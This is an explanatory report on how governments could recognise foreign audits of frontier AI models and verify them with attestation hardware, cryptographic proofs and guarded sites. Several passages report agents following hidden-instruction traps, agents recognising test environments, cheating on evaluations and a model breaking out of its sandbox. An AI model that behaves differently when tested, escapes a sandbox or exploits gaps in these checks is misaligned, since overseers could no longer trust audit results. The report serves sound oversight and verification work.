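| Safeguards | Tests with the safeguards on and off | The danger from ordinary customers and from thieves |
| Tools | Web browser and command line, but no email | Whether a version that can send email needs another test |
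| Elicitation effort | Three examiners for four weeks, with a stated computing budget for each task | Whether a determined attacker might do better |
| Access | The model's written reasoning, but not its weights | Which claims the auditor took on trust |
| Test contents | 100 hacking tasks, 60 of them secret, and no biology tests | Which dangers nobody has checked |
| Result and uncertainty | 60 tasks completed with safeguards off (95% interval: 50% to 69%) and 3 with them on | Whether the result is clearly above or below Australia's limit |
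| Independence | A fixed fee from the developer, which could remove only trade secrets from the report | How far to trust the auditor's judgement |

The safeguards and tools need separate entries because a version number doesn't fully describe a product. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "configuration drift" for changes that affect how a model behaves in use without changing the model itself. A company might give the model a new tool, relax a filter or send some customers' questions to a different model. The report should therefore list the changes that would make it invalid. Australia would also need proof that the version on sale is the one that was tested.

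Test contents are the hardest to share. If ten regulators each receive the 60 secret hacking tasks, a leak becomes more likely, and a developer could then train its next model on them. In biology, the questions and answers may themselves be dangerous. The auditor could instead describe every test, publish a few examples and let foreign officials read the rest under supervision. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests planting recognisable data in the tests so auditors can later find out whether a model was trained on them.

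### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after very different amounts of work. To show this difference, Miles Brundage and his co-authors proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A level describes how confident the auditor is in the conclusion, so an audit with a high AAL could still conclude that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| Level | Typical work | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost | Readiness, as of January 2026 |
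|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, mostly sending questions to several versions of one system | Gaps between the company's documents and its practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possible already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work with internal documents, staff interviews and repeats of the company's own tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
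| AAL-3, high | Years of access to all models, staff and major decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027, with prompt investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous checks by several separate teams, including hardware inspections and unannounced visits | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027, with prompt investment |

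Brundage and his co-authors call the cost figures loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

At AAL-1, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that Heron could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the auditor might add that it had repeated the developer's tests and confirmed that the developer followed its release rules. Australia could rely much more on the second report, but it takes months to produce. A 30-day review could not reach AAL-2 unless the auditor had started work long before the developer submitted the finished model.

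The right level also depends on how far the foreign government trusts the company and the country that supervised the audit. Australia might accept AAL-2 for Heron because it doubts that an American company would run an elaborate deception, but China probably would not accept it. The paper suggests that AAL-4 may eventually be necessary to verify safety cooperation between the United States and China.

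An audit's level alone doesn't show whether the audit is good enough. Two AAL-2 audits could cover different dangers, and an auditor could claim a higher level than its work justified. The paper therefore proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the American board that oversees the firms that audit listed companies.

### Joint tests by government institutes

Government AI institutes have already tested models together. Their international network has ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. It has published three joint exercises, which mainly aimed to improve testing methods.

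The first was a pilot in October and November 2024, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on school mathematics problems, questions about a given text, and general knowledge in fourteen languages. According to Singapore AISI's *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, their experts met weekly and recorded choices such as how much randomness to allow in the answers and how long they could be. NIST acknowledged that the tests were probably too easy to separate good models from better ones, but the institutes wanted to learn about the process. TechRepublic's *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* reported that small differences in method could affect the results even in these simple tests.

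Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested whether results change with the language used, according to Singapore AISI's *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025). Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages on its own platform, and other members helped judge the answers. One finding was that models tested in Kiswahili sometimes added a disclaimer but still gave part of the harmful instructions.

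The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some asked the agent to commit fraud. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file containing hidden instructions to send private data to a stranger. The agents used simulated tools, so they could not cause real harm.

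A large closed model behaved acceptably in about 46% of cases on average, and a smaller open model in about 23%. The larger model did worse in French than in English, while the smaller one did better in French (35%, against 24% in English). A French regulator therefore could not correct an English result for language simply by lowering the score.

These percentages are also hard to interpret. Refusing counted as a pass on harmful tasks but a failure on innocent ones. The French team concluded that regulators should look at each kind of task separately. Canadian testers found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi, probably because the models were worse at following them. They expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as the models' command of the language improves.

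People and AI judges often disagreed about the same behaviour. Depending on the language, one AI judge disagreed with the human verdict in 15% to 36% of cases and the other in 23% to 41%. Sometimes an AI judge misread the task, for example by classifying a transfer of money from stolen accounts as harmless. Sometimes an agent began a harmful task and then stopped to ask a question. Human reviewers failed the agent because it had started the task, while some AI judges passed it because it hadn't finished. An audit report should therefore define a pass and disclose who or what judged the results.

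Taking part in such exercises does not prove that an institute could repeat the audit alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined every member's role and found that the lead institutes always ran the models. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. The United States did not take part in the third, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise.

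### The joint American and British tests

The United States and Britain have also jointly tested unreleased models. Their first published results, in November 2024, concerned an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the two countries' AI safety institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024). The tests covered biology, hacking, software development and safeguards.

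A month later the two institutes published results for OpenAI's o1. The American institute gave it 40 public hacking challenges, and it solved 45%, while the best earlier model tested solved 35%. The British institute used 47 challenges, some of them private. o1 solved 36% of those at "apprentice" level, compared with 46% for the best earlier model. Depending on which result they read, someone might think o1 was the most dangerous model for hacking so far or a step backwards.

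The two institutes set different tasks, so neither necessarily made a mistake. Using different tasks made the combined evidence more informative but meant that neither result confirmed the other. To check a foreign laboratory's competence, a regulator needs some tests that both sides run in the same way. Different tests are more useful for finding dangers that one laboratory missed.

### How the test set-up changes a score

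The hacking part of the 2025 exercise looked at this problem directly. UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open models on two sets of challenges, with 40 and 79 tasks. They gave each model ten attempts per task, then varied one setting at a time.

The choice of challenges mattered most. Changing the instructions or removing one tool had no significant effect. Models solved almost no extra tasks when the limit on the text they could process and produce doubled from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, though Seah and colleagues warn that stronger models may make better use of a larger budget. UK AISI later gave a similar warning that low-budget tests can understate hacking ability. An auditor could show Australia's regulator how the score rises with the token budget and whether it has levelled off.

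Repeated attempts also make a large difference. On the set of 79 tasks, one model solved 49% of the tasks in some attempts but not in others. The figure for the other model was 57%. Suppose Heron has a 20% chance of solving a task each time it tries. Its chance of solving the task at least once in ten independent attempts is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 ≈ 89%

One auditor could report 20% and another 89% for the same model and task. The higher figure is the better guide if an attacker can easily keep trying.

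Faults in the test can change the result too. A keyword search found signs of problems with the test computers, such as missing files, in 40% of one model's failures and 13% of the other's. The models could have solved those tasks another way, but the faults may have made them look less capable than they were.

The exercise also shows why a foreign regulator should ask for the underlying results. In its detailed findings, more randomness in the answers hurt Model E and barely affected Model F. The summary at the end of the same section reverses the two models, and a regulator who received only the summary could not notice the error.

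### Models that recognise tests

Knowing the exact set-up helps only if the model behaves the same way in real use. In the 2025 exercise, some agents detected that their surroundings were simulated. One generated a false identity for a social security application while advising that people should use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". In the English tests, reviewers found at least two such cases for one model and five for the other. These numbers are small, but they exclude any cases in which an agent detected the simulation without mentioning it.

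In a more systematic 2025 study, Joe Needham and colleagues gave models about 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. If shown one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would correctly pick the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for human judges. A model's ability to tell the difference does not prove that it would behave differently when tested.

Unrealistic tests can mislead even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, more than 100 experts warned that current tests often fail to predict real-world performance (cited in Tiedrich, 2026, *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*).

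Heron's auditor should report how often the model mentioned being in a test, and whether a more realistic test changed its behaviour. If the American report omits both, an Australian regulator could order just the more realistic test. Repeating the original test would be less useful, because Heron might recognise it again.

### Legal openings for recognition

A foreign regulator needs legal authority to use an audit report, however good the report is. Article 39 of the EU AI Act seems to provide this. It allows assessment bodies outside the EU to do the work of European notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the act's requirements or an equivalent standard.

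But notified bodies assess high-risk systems, such as certain medical products, and Heron is a general-purpose model. If a company built a diagnostic tool on Heron, an American body might one day certify the tool under Article 39. It could not certify Heron itself, because the act requires no such certificate for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises directly. The Commission's power to appoint independent experts may be more useful here, since the Commission could perhaps hire the team that had already audited Heron in the United States.

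Under California's SB 53, a developer can meet the state's rules on reporting serious safety incidents by following federal rules instead, if the state's emergency services office has designated those rules as at least as strict. That provision does not cover audits or foreign rules, but a legislature could borrow its wording, for example to write a clause accepting foreign audits that meet a "substantially equivalent" standard. Ziosi and colleagues expect many governments to want confidence in a model's testing before they allow its release, so there should be demand for such a clause.

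The EU's voluntary Code of Practice offers a more practical route for frontier models. Its signatories must give the AI Office a Model Report that describes their evaluations, and they could send much of the same evidence to Australia. Christoph wants the AI Office to set a common template for this evidence, because otherwise each country may invent its own.

The OECD already runs a common reporting framework, named after the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Companies voluntarily answer questions on seven themes, including risk evaluation, security and incident management, and the OECD publishes their answers. *Bridging frameworks* (Ségerie and Salter, 2026) reports that 80% of the questions in the latest version relate to EU requirements, and that 58% of those have strong or partial alignment (about 46% of all the questions). The framework could save paperwork, but it cannot replace an audit because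 companies write the answers themselves.

OpenAI's federal blueprint calls for common standards that allow "interoperable audits across jurisdictions". These are the yearly audits of whether a company follows safety rules. The blueprint does not propose that other countries accept CAISI's pre-release evaluations of models. Heron's developer might therefore get one company audit that several countries accept and still face a separate model test in each.

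### Would cheap compliance spread by itself?

Christoph argues that countries could accept foreign audits without a treaty. If a company can satisfy the EU with a clear, reusable set of documents, it will offer the same documents everywhere, and other governments can accept them for less than it would cost to build their own audit systems. He thinks this applies best to countries that import AI. Countries that want an AI industry may prefer to pay more and develop their own evaluators.

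Companies published 25 reports under the OECD framework in 2025. After the OECD simplified the form in May 2026, it received 31 between June and September (Rendtorff-Smith, Choi and Russo, 2026, *Inside AI risk management*). The simpler form may well have encouraged more companies to submit reports. But the OECD also opened the process to more small firms and to companies that only use AI, so the increase does not prove that frontier developers found reporting more attractive.

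The saving on audit fees is also small for a large developer. Five separate AAL-2 audits of Heron might cost $5 million, or 0.25% of the company's $2 billion annual revenue, while a month's delay would postpone about $100 million in sales. The developer would care about a common report mainly if it led foreign regulators to decide faster, which is up to them.

Foreign regulators have their own reasons to accept or refuse an audit result. A small country could save most of the cost of an evaluation institute by accepting one, which supports Christoph's point about importers. But when the US government asked developers in September 2026 to withhold their newest models from UK AISI, it was worried about security, and a better template would not have changed that. Christoph's exception for countries with industrial ambitions is also large, since it could include the United States, China and France,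 where companies build the models that others want to inspect.

A weak audit standard can also spread because it costs less to meet. If several countries accepted either an AAL-1 or an AAL-2 report, a developer in a hurry would probably choose AAL-1, which is cheaper and quicker. Governments that want the benefits Christoph describes should agree on a minimum assurance level before they accept each other's reports.

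### Choosing a lenient auditor

Suppose Australia accepts reports from two foreign auditors. Auditor A misses 5% of dangerous models, and auditor B misses 20%. If developers can choose freely, those that fear a bad result will go to B. In the worst case, every developer of a dangerous model chooses B, and 20% of dangerous models get through, the same as if Australia accepted only B's reports.

If Australia assigned an auditor at random, the average would be (5% + 20%)/2 = 12.5%. If it required approval from both, a dangerous model would get through only when both missed the danger. With independent errors, the chance of that is:

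0.05 × 0.20 = 0.01, or 1%

Requiring both audits would mean more false alarms as well as an extra fee. If each auditor wrongly flagged 10% of safe models, again independently, at least one of them would flag 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%. Regulators would need a quick way to resolve disagreements, or they would hold up nearly twice as many safe models as with one audit.

The 1% figure also depends heavily on the errors being independent. Suppose the two auditors use many of the same tests, and 4 of every 100 dangerous models have an ability that those tests don't cover. Both auditors miss those four. A misses one more for reasons of its own, and B misses 16 more. If these other errors are independent, the expected number of further models that both miss is:

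96 × (1/96) × (16/96) ≈ 0.17

Together the auditors would miss about 4.2% of dangerous models, over four times the earlier figure. The second audit would improve only slightly on A's alone.

Auditors can share weaknesses in other ways. They might hire the same biology specialists, rely on the same false document from the developer, or test a model that recognises both of their tests. In the 2025 hacking exercise, all three institutes used the same two sets of challenges, so a fault in a test computer could have lowered the scores that all three recorded. For AAL-4, *Frontier AI Auditing* asks for several teams with "no shared dependencies", which would be difficult while so few specialists exist.

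Common tests help a regulator compare different auditors' work, but they also make the auditors more likely to miss the same danger. Christoph proposes a common reporting format that leaves auditors free to use different methods. Auditors could also run a small set of identical tests to check their competence, then spend most of their time on their own private tests.

Limits on free choice would also help. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and ways of paying auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit. It notes that other industries treat a client as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once that client supplies 10% or 15% of the auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for five frontier companies would get an average of 20% of its fees from each, so it would need other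 clients or another source of money.

### Full recognition or shared evidence

Under full recognition, Heron's developer would get one audit and one decision, but Australia would have to accept any mistake that the approved American auditor made.

Under reliance, Australia would read the full report and decide for itself. It might have ten days, for example, to ask questions and order any missing test. If the American auditor had not tested Heron's ability to help with biological weapons, Australia could order only that test. It could also use the same scores but set a lower limit for hacking ability than the United States did.

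If ten countries each ordered an AAL-2 audit, the total cost would be at least $10 million. If they shared one $1 million audit and each spent $100,000 reviewing it and filling any gaps, the total would be about $2 million. The $100,000 is an assumption, but reviewing an audit should cost much less than repeating it. The ten reviews could run at the same time, so Heron would wait ten days after the audit, provided nobody ordered a long new test.

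Any country could still refuse to accept a foreign audit report, so a government that wanted to protect its own AI companies might keep finding gaps in it. The countries could limit this by agreeing that a regulator must name the missing evidence in writing and may repeat a test only if it has a specific reason to doubt the result.

Ten reviews of one report are much weaker than ten independent audits. If the auditor missed something and the report contained no trace of it, all ten regulators would probably miss it too. Countries with their own institutes could divide up additional tests, with one examining Heron's hacking ability using different tools and another trying to get past its safeguards in Japanese. Countries without an institute would mostly have to follow the others' decisions, which for them would be close to full recognition.

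Full recognition might still work for parts of an audit on which competent teams nearly always agree, such as checking that the company has kept its incident records and restricted access to the weights. Regulators have less reason to accept another country's judgment of how dangerous Heron is, since the American and British institutes disagreed on whether o1 was better at hacking than its predecessors.

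## Verifying an audit across borders without handing over the model

Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will let a frontier model go on sale until it has scored below agreed limits on tests of hacking and biological weapons. American auditors report that a model called Heron passed, but Chinese officials have no reason to believe them. The officials want proof that the tests ran on Heron and that Heron is the model now answering customers. The developer won't give them the weights, and they won't show the developer their secret test questions. Allies can read each other's full audit reports and ask for more tests, but a rival would assume the report might be false.

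Cryptography and secure hardware can show which file the auditors tested and what score it got without revealing the file, but they can't show that the tests were any good.

### A protocol in four steps

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed and built a system that works roughly as follows.

First, the developer publishes a cryptographic hash of Heron's weights. A hash function turns a file of any size, including Heron's 2 terabytes of weights, into a short string, often 256 bits long. Anyone who hashes the same file gets the same string, but changing a single weight gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same string, or to work out the weights from the string.

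Second, both sides load their secrets into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed part of a computer. The hardware encrypts the TEE's memory so that even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read or alter its contents. The computer starts from public software that both sides have inspected. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a key that never leaves the chip, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The Chinese officials check the signature with the manufacturer's public key, then encrypt their tests so that only this TEE can open them. The developer does the same with the weights.

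Third, the software in the TEE runs the tests, keeping the model and the test program in a sandbox so neither can tamper with the measurements. The chip signs a statement that binds the result to the hashes of the weights, the test program and the questions. The statement goes into a public log.

Fourth, the developer also uses TEEs for the servers that answer customers. The software on each server hashes the model and stops if the hash differs from the one in the signed audit. Every answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model.

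| Step | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the hash | The developer has committed to one exact set of weights | Whether the company sells those weights as Heron, and what other models it has |
| Load the TEE | Both sides know which software will handle their secrets | Whether someone has compromised the hardware |
| Sign the result | These weights got this score on these tests | Whether the tests were good and the model behaved normally |
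| Check the servers | An attested answer came from the audited weights | Servers without attestation, use inside the company, and changed safeguards |

The developer can change safeguards without touching the weights, for example by removing a filter that blocks hacking requests. The attestation should therefore also cover the filters and the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), one Microsoft service already does some of this by publishing a policy that names the approved versions of the model, its system prompt and the software that runs it.

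Updates cause the opposite problem. A trivial correction to Heron changes the hash as much as a month of extra training, so the hash shows that the model changed but not whether the change matters. The two states would still need a rule about which updates require a new audit.

A company could also run audited servers for inspectors and a different model for everyone else. Inspectors can catch this by posing as ordinary customers. If 1% of requests went to another model, the chance of finding at least one in 300 random requests would be:

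1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

This works only if the company can't recognise the inspectors. It also misses models that the company uses only internally, such as the unreleased OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox.

The prototype releases only one overall result, which protects secrets but can mislead. A sealed audit of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, could have reported just one of METR's two time horizons and hidden how much the result depended on how cheating was treated. The software could also release scores for each type of task and the number of suspected cheating attempts, but both states would have to check that the extra detail revealed nothing sensitive.

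### What secure hardware costs

Schnabl and colleagues tested their system on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that they compressed to four bits per weight. They gave it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic conversations. The TEE ran on ordinary processors in Amazon's cloud and handled 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an unprotected graphics chip (GPU). By their price table, 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the TEE and $0.12 on the GPU, or about 48 times as much. (Their headline figure of 21.7 times compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside a TEE.)

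The compressed model answered 51.4% of the knowledge questions correctly and the uncompressed one answered 58.9%, though the two also ran with different context sizes. If auditors had to compress Heron to test it, they might underestimate its hacking ability.

GPUs with built-in protection have since removed most of the slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran a model with 229 billion parameters with the protection on and off. The protection reduced speed by about 1.5% on four GPUs and 3% on eight, although speed fell by 30% to 40% when the software was badly configured. Attestation adds little delay, about 1.2 seconds in *EnclaveX* (2026) on a system with an earlier Nvidia GPU.

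Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company that may have an interest in reporting low overhead. But the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also reports overhead of under 7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

As recently as April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described protected GPUs as unable to share a workload. The Blackwell results show that they can, but only within the same machine. The eight GPUs have about 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, or 1,464 in total, but Heron needs 2,000 at two bytes per parameter. It would fit at one byte per parameter, and testing that version would be fair if the developer also sold the model in that form.

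Asad and Grunseid measured speed but did not check whether the protection resists attack. According to the *Crypto x AI* survey, designers of these systems have accepted weaker resistance to physical attacks in exchange for speed. That is reasonable when a cloud company guards the building, but here the host might be the adversary. Chinese engineers could try to extract Heron's weights if the machine were in China, and American engineers could try to forge a pass if it were in California. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks the technology is probably good enough for commercial models but warns against relying on it if the United States or China tried hard to break it.

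Both sides must also trust the chip manufacturer. Intel and Nvidia, which made the chips in the Blackwell tests, are American, and Chinese officials might suspect that the US government could order them to sign a false attestation. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on several manufacturers' hardware. If an attacker has an independent 5% chance of breaking each of three systems, and all three must agree, the chance of a forged result falls to 0.05³, or about 0.01%. But all three would hold the weights, so the chance that at least one leaked them would rise to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Because of this added risk, Heron's developer would probably be less willing than China to accept the arrangement.

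### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a statement is true without learning anything else. In an audit, the statement would be that the committed weights produced a particular answer to a particular prompt. Nobody has to trust a chip manufacturer, because the evidence is mathematical.

To make the proof, the developer's software rewrites the model's arithmetic as equations between polynomials. If the developer cheats, two polynomials that should be identical will differ. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points, so if the verifier picks a random point from N possible ones, the chance of missing the difference is at most:

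d/N

Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at a point chosen at random from N values with probability at most d/N, which is about 5 × 10^−14 when d is 1 million and N is 2^64. The verifier can therefore check a few random points instead of repeating the whole calculation, and random masking keeps the weights secret.

Making these proofs used to be extremely slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an older system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Another system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens for the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4 Maverick, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

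In November 2026 Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, which handles the same model at about 110 tokens a second on one GPU. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that a proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and that an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes the developer 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. Making the proofs still takes 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally.

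FlashProve would be fast enough for an audit. If Heron attempted 100 hacking tasks with 2.5 million tokens each, one GPU would need about 26 days to prove all the work, and 100 GPUs would need about six hours. Text length is a bigger obstacle, because FlashProve handles only 1,024 tokens at a time and a hacking agent has to keep track of far more.

FlashProve proves the behaviour of a modified model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the most likely next token. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding can vary between machines, and often pick tokens at random. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies produced in the ordinary way matched the modified model's first choice at every token. A company could avoid the mismatch by serving customers the whole-number version, if that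 version performed well enough.

*zkLLMPoT* (2026) comes closer to proving an audit result. It proves that committed weights get a stated score on a given set of text sequences, without revealing anything else to the auditor about the weights or the model's intermediate calculations. But the sequences are public, so developers could train on them, and a score on fixed text is weak evidence of whether a model acting as an agent could break into a network over several hours.

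Other systems make different compromises. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) can prove that a model with 32 billion parameters produced a given reply of up to 16,384 tokens, including the random choice of tokens. This takes 41 to 50 times the normal running time. The proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) checks random parts of the floating-point calculation that the company ran. At the default settings, a company could replace almost half the tokens in every reply without being caught, and the complete private proofs so far cover only much smaller models.

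Random checks also made it possible for Lim and Yong (2026), in *Seal, Then Sample*, to work with a 70-billion-parameter model. They divided its calculation into 163 parts and proved five of them, the first, the last and three chosen at random, in about 21 minutes. If exactly one of the other 161 parts were false, the chance of checking it would be 3/161, or 1.9%. After k independent audits of the same fault, the chance of catching it is:

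1 − (1 − 3/161)^k

The chance of detecting cheating reaches 50% after 37 audits and 95% after 160. Those odds might deter a company that cheats on every request, but they would not reassure China about a single audit of Heron.

### A site that both states guard

The two states could instead build a small data centre that both of them guard. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that uses cryptographic commitments. Heron's developer would train and run the model on its own computers, which would publish commitments as they ran. The developer would later take the data to the jointly guarded centre, where computers would check the data against the commitments, run the tests and release only the agreed results.

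Neither state could then open the machines alone. The two states could also buy more chips than they needed, take apart a random sample and use the rest. But the developer would have to bring its weights to a building with Chinese guards, and both sides would have to agree on how to destroy the drives afterwards.

Harack gives no cost estimate. Testing Heron might take only a few servers, so guards, construction and hardware inspections would probably cost more than computing. Scher and Thiergart argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. For a few dozen models a year, physical access seems more practical than waiting for secure chips to be perfected.

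| Route | Largest model in the results above | Measured cost | Whom both states must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE on ordinary processors (Schnabl and colleagues) | 8 billion parameters, compressed | About 48 times the GPU cost | The manufacturer and whoever holds the machine |
| TEE on GPUs (Asad and Grunseid) | 229 billion | 1.5% to 3% | The manufacturer and whoever holds the machine |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a reply (FlashProve) | 400 billion | 72 to 94 times the GPU time | Nobody, if the proof software is correct |
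| Jointly guarded site | No trial | No estimate | Each other's guards and hardware inspectors |

### Limits on training need different evidence

None of these methods shows whether a country has trained a model it never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem. To solve it, states would have to account for the work of every known AI data centre and look for hidden ones.

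Accounting for a known data centre is partly arithmetic. Assume that one GPU does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then 100,000 GPUs running for 90 days can do:

100,000 × 7.8 million seconds × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 operations

Heron needed about 100,000 GPUs for 90 days. If power meters showed that 200,000 GPUs had been busy during that time and the developer had declared only Heron, inspectors would ask what the other 100,000 had been doing.

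Inspectors also need to know where the chips are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists live video tours, which are fairly well established, and a newer method that measures how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of the server. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to learn what the chips are doing. Inspectors could record the traffic on the cables that link a data centre to the outside world, without needing a processor that both states trust.

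Hidden data centres are harder to check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that a site with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips can be detected, but this finding rests on a single analysis, and active concealment needs more study. At the rate assumed above, a site of that size would take about two years and five months to train Heron, and 29 days to train a model at the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. Running a finished model takes far less hardware, so satellites and power records would probably miss a secret copy of Heron on a few servers.

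Most audit laws don't require a search for undeclared models. If Australia wants to know whether the Heron on sale there passed its tests, it can ignore undeclared models in other countries. A pact between the United States and China would need both kinds of verification, because either government could submit a harmless model for testing and keep a dangerous one for its armed forces.

### How ready the methods are

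Companies and allied governments could start verifying audits with existing technology. Harack describes a pilot in which the non-profit OpenMined, UK AISI and Anthropic inspected each other's code and ran it on private data without exchanging the data. He thinks the approach could work at scale today, but that a more robust system will take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The pilot involved organisations that already cooperated, so it provides little evidence of how well the method would withstand a determined attack.

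Baker and colleagues expect that states will be able to evade secure chips, network taps and power sensors until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation, but they depend on people being willing to report their own employer or government. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers site inspection usable now, but not yet the highest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing*. An American–Chinese agreement may require that level.

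Some of these ratings go out of date quickly. In September 2026, *Beyond Training* put zero-knowledge proofs in its "Requires R&D" category, noting that they had been demonstrated only on small models. Two months later, FlashProve worked on a model with 400 billion parameters, although its cost and its limitation to short texts still make it impractical for normal use.

### The comparison with nuclear safeguards

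Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. A state may want to prove that a sealed container holds weapons-grade plutonium without revealing the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on "information barriers" for this purpose. A detector measures the radiation inside the container, and the inspector sees only a green or red light. As with a TEE, the host worries that the device might leak secrets, and the inspector worries that the host might have rigged it.

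The IAEA also keeps accounts of nuclear material to check that states haven't diverted it to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines which of the agency's methods could work for AI. Accounting carries over best to chips, which are physical, can be counted and use a lot of power. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state refuses to cooperate, and an AI agreement could treat a server that provides no attestation in the same way.

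The comparison is much weaker for the models themselves. Someone could copy Heron onto a portable drive while the original stayed under seal, which is impossible with plutonium. A model may also detect a test and behave differently, whereas plutonium gives off characteristic radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. Physicists know which mix of isotopes makes plutonium suitable for weapons, but there is no agreed score at which a model becomes dangerous.

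An AI agreement would also differ politically from nuclear safeguards, because it would have to begin with the countries those safeguards mostly exempt. The IAEA does most of its inspections in countries without nuclear weapons, and the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to it. Two of those five, the United States and China, have most of the frontier AI developers.

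## International bodies proposed to run or recognise audits

Secure hardware might prove to Chinese officials that Heron got a particular score on a test. Governments would still have to agree on who writes the test, who runs it and what happens to a country that ignores the result. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several international bodies for this work. Some would inspect models directly, while others would only check that each country's regulator does its job.

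| Design | Who sets the standard | Who audits models | Who decides on release | How members are checked | What happens to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of countries | An international body, with national regulators | National regulators or their auditors | Each country | The body audits each country's regulation | Members restrict trade with them |
| Inspectorate on the nuclear model | An international agency | The agency's inspectors | The agency could restrict a release | Inspections of companies and data centres | Suppliers may refuse to sell them chips |
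| Network of AI institutes | No binding standard, but shared methods | Each national institute | Each country | No formal check | Nothing |
| US–China dialogue | No common standard so far | Each country | Each country | No formal check | Nothing |

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO) that would certify countries, a method it calls jurisdictional certification. IAIO assessors would check whether the United States had written the agreed minimum standards into law and whether the American regulator could enforce them. If so, the IAIO would certify the United States, and American officials or auditors, not the IAIO, would examine Heron under American law.

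Members would ban products whose supply chain included AI from an uncertified country, and could also refuse to export chips and other inputs to that country. In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write these bans into law to get a certificate. If Australia, for example, let in a cheap uncertified model, it could lose its certificate and its access to other members' markets. International sanctions usually fail when too few countries join in, but the risk of losing access would give each member a reason to enforce these bans unless the members agreed together not to.

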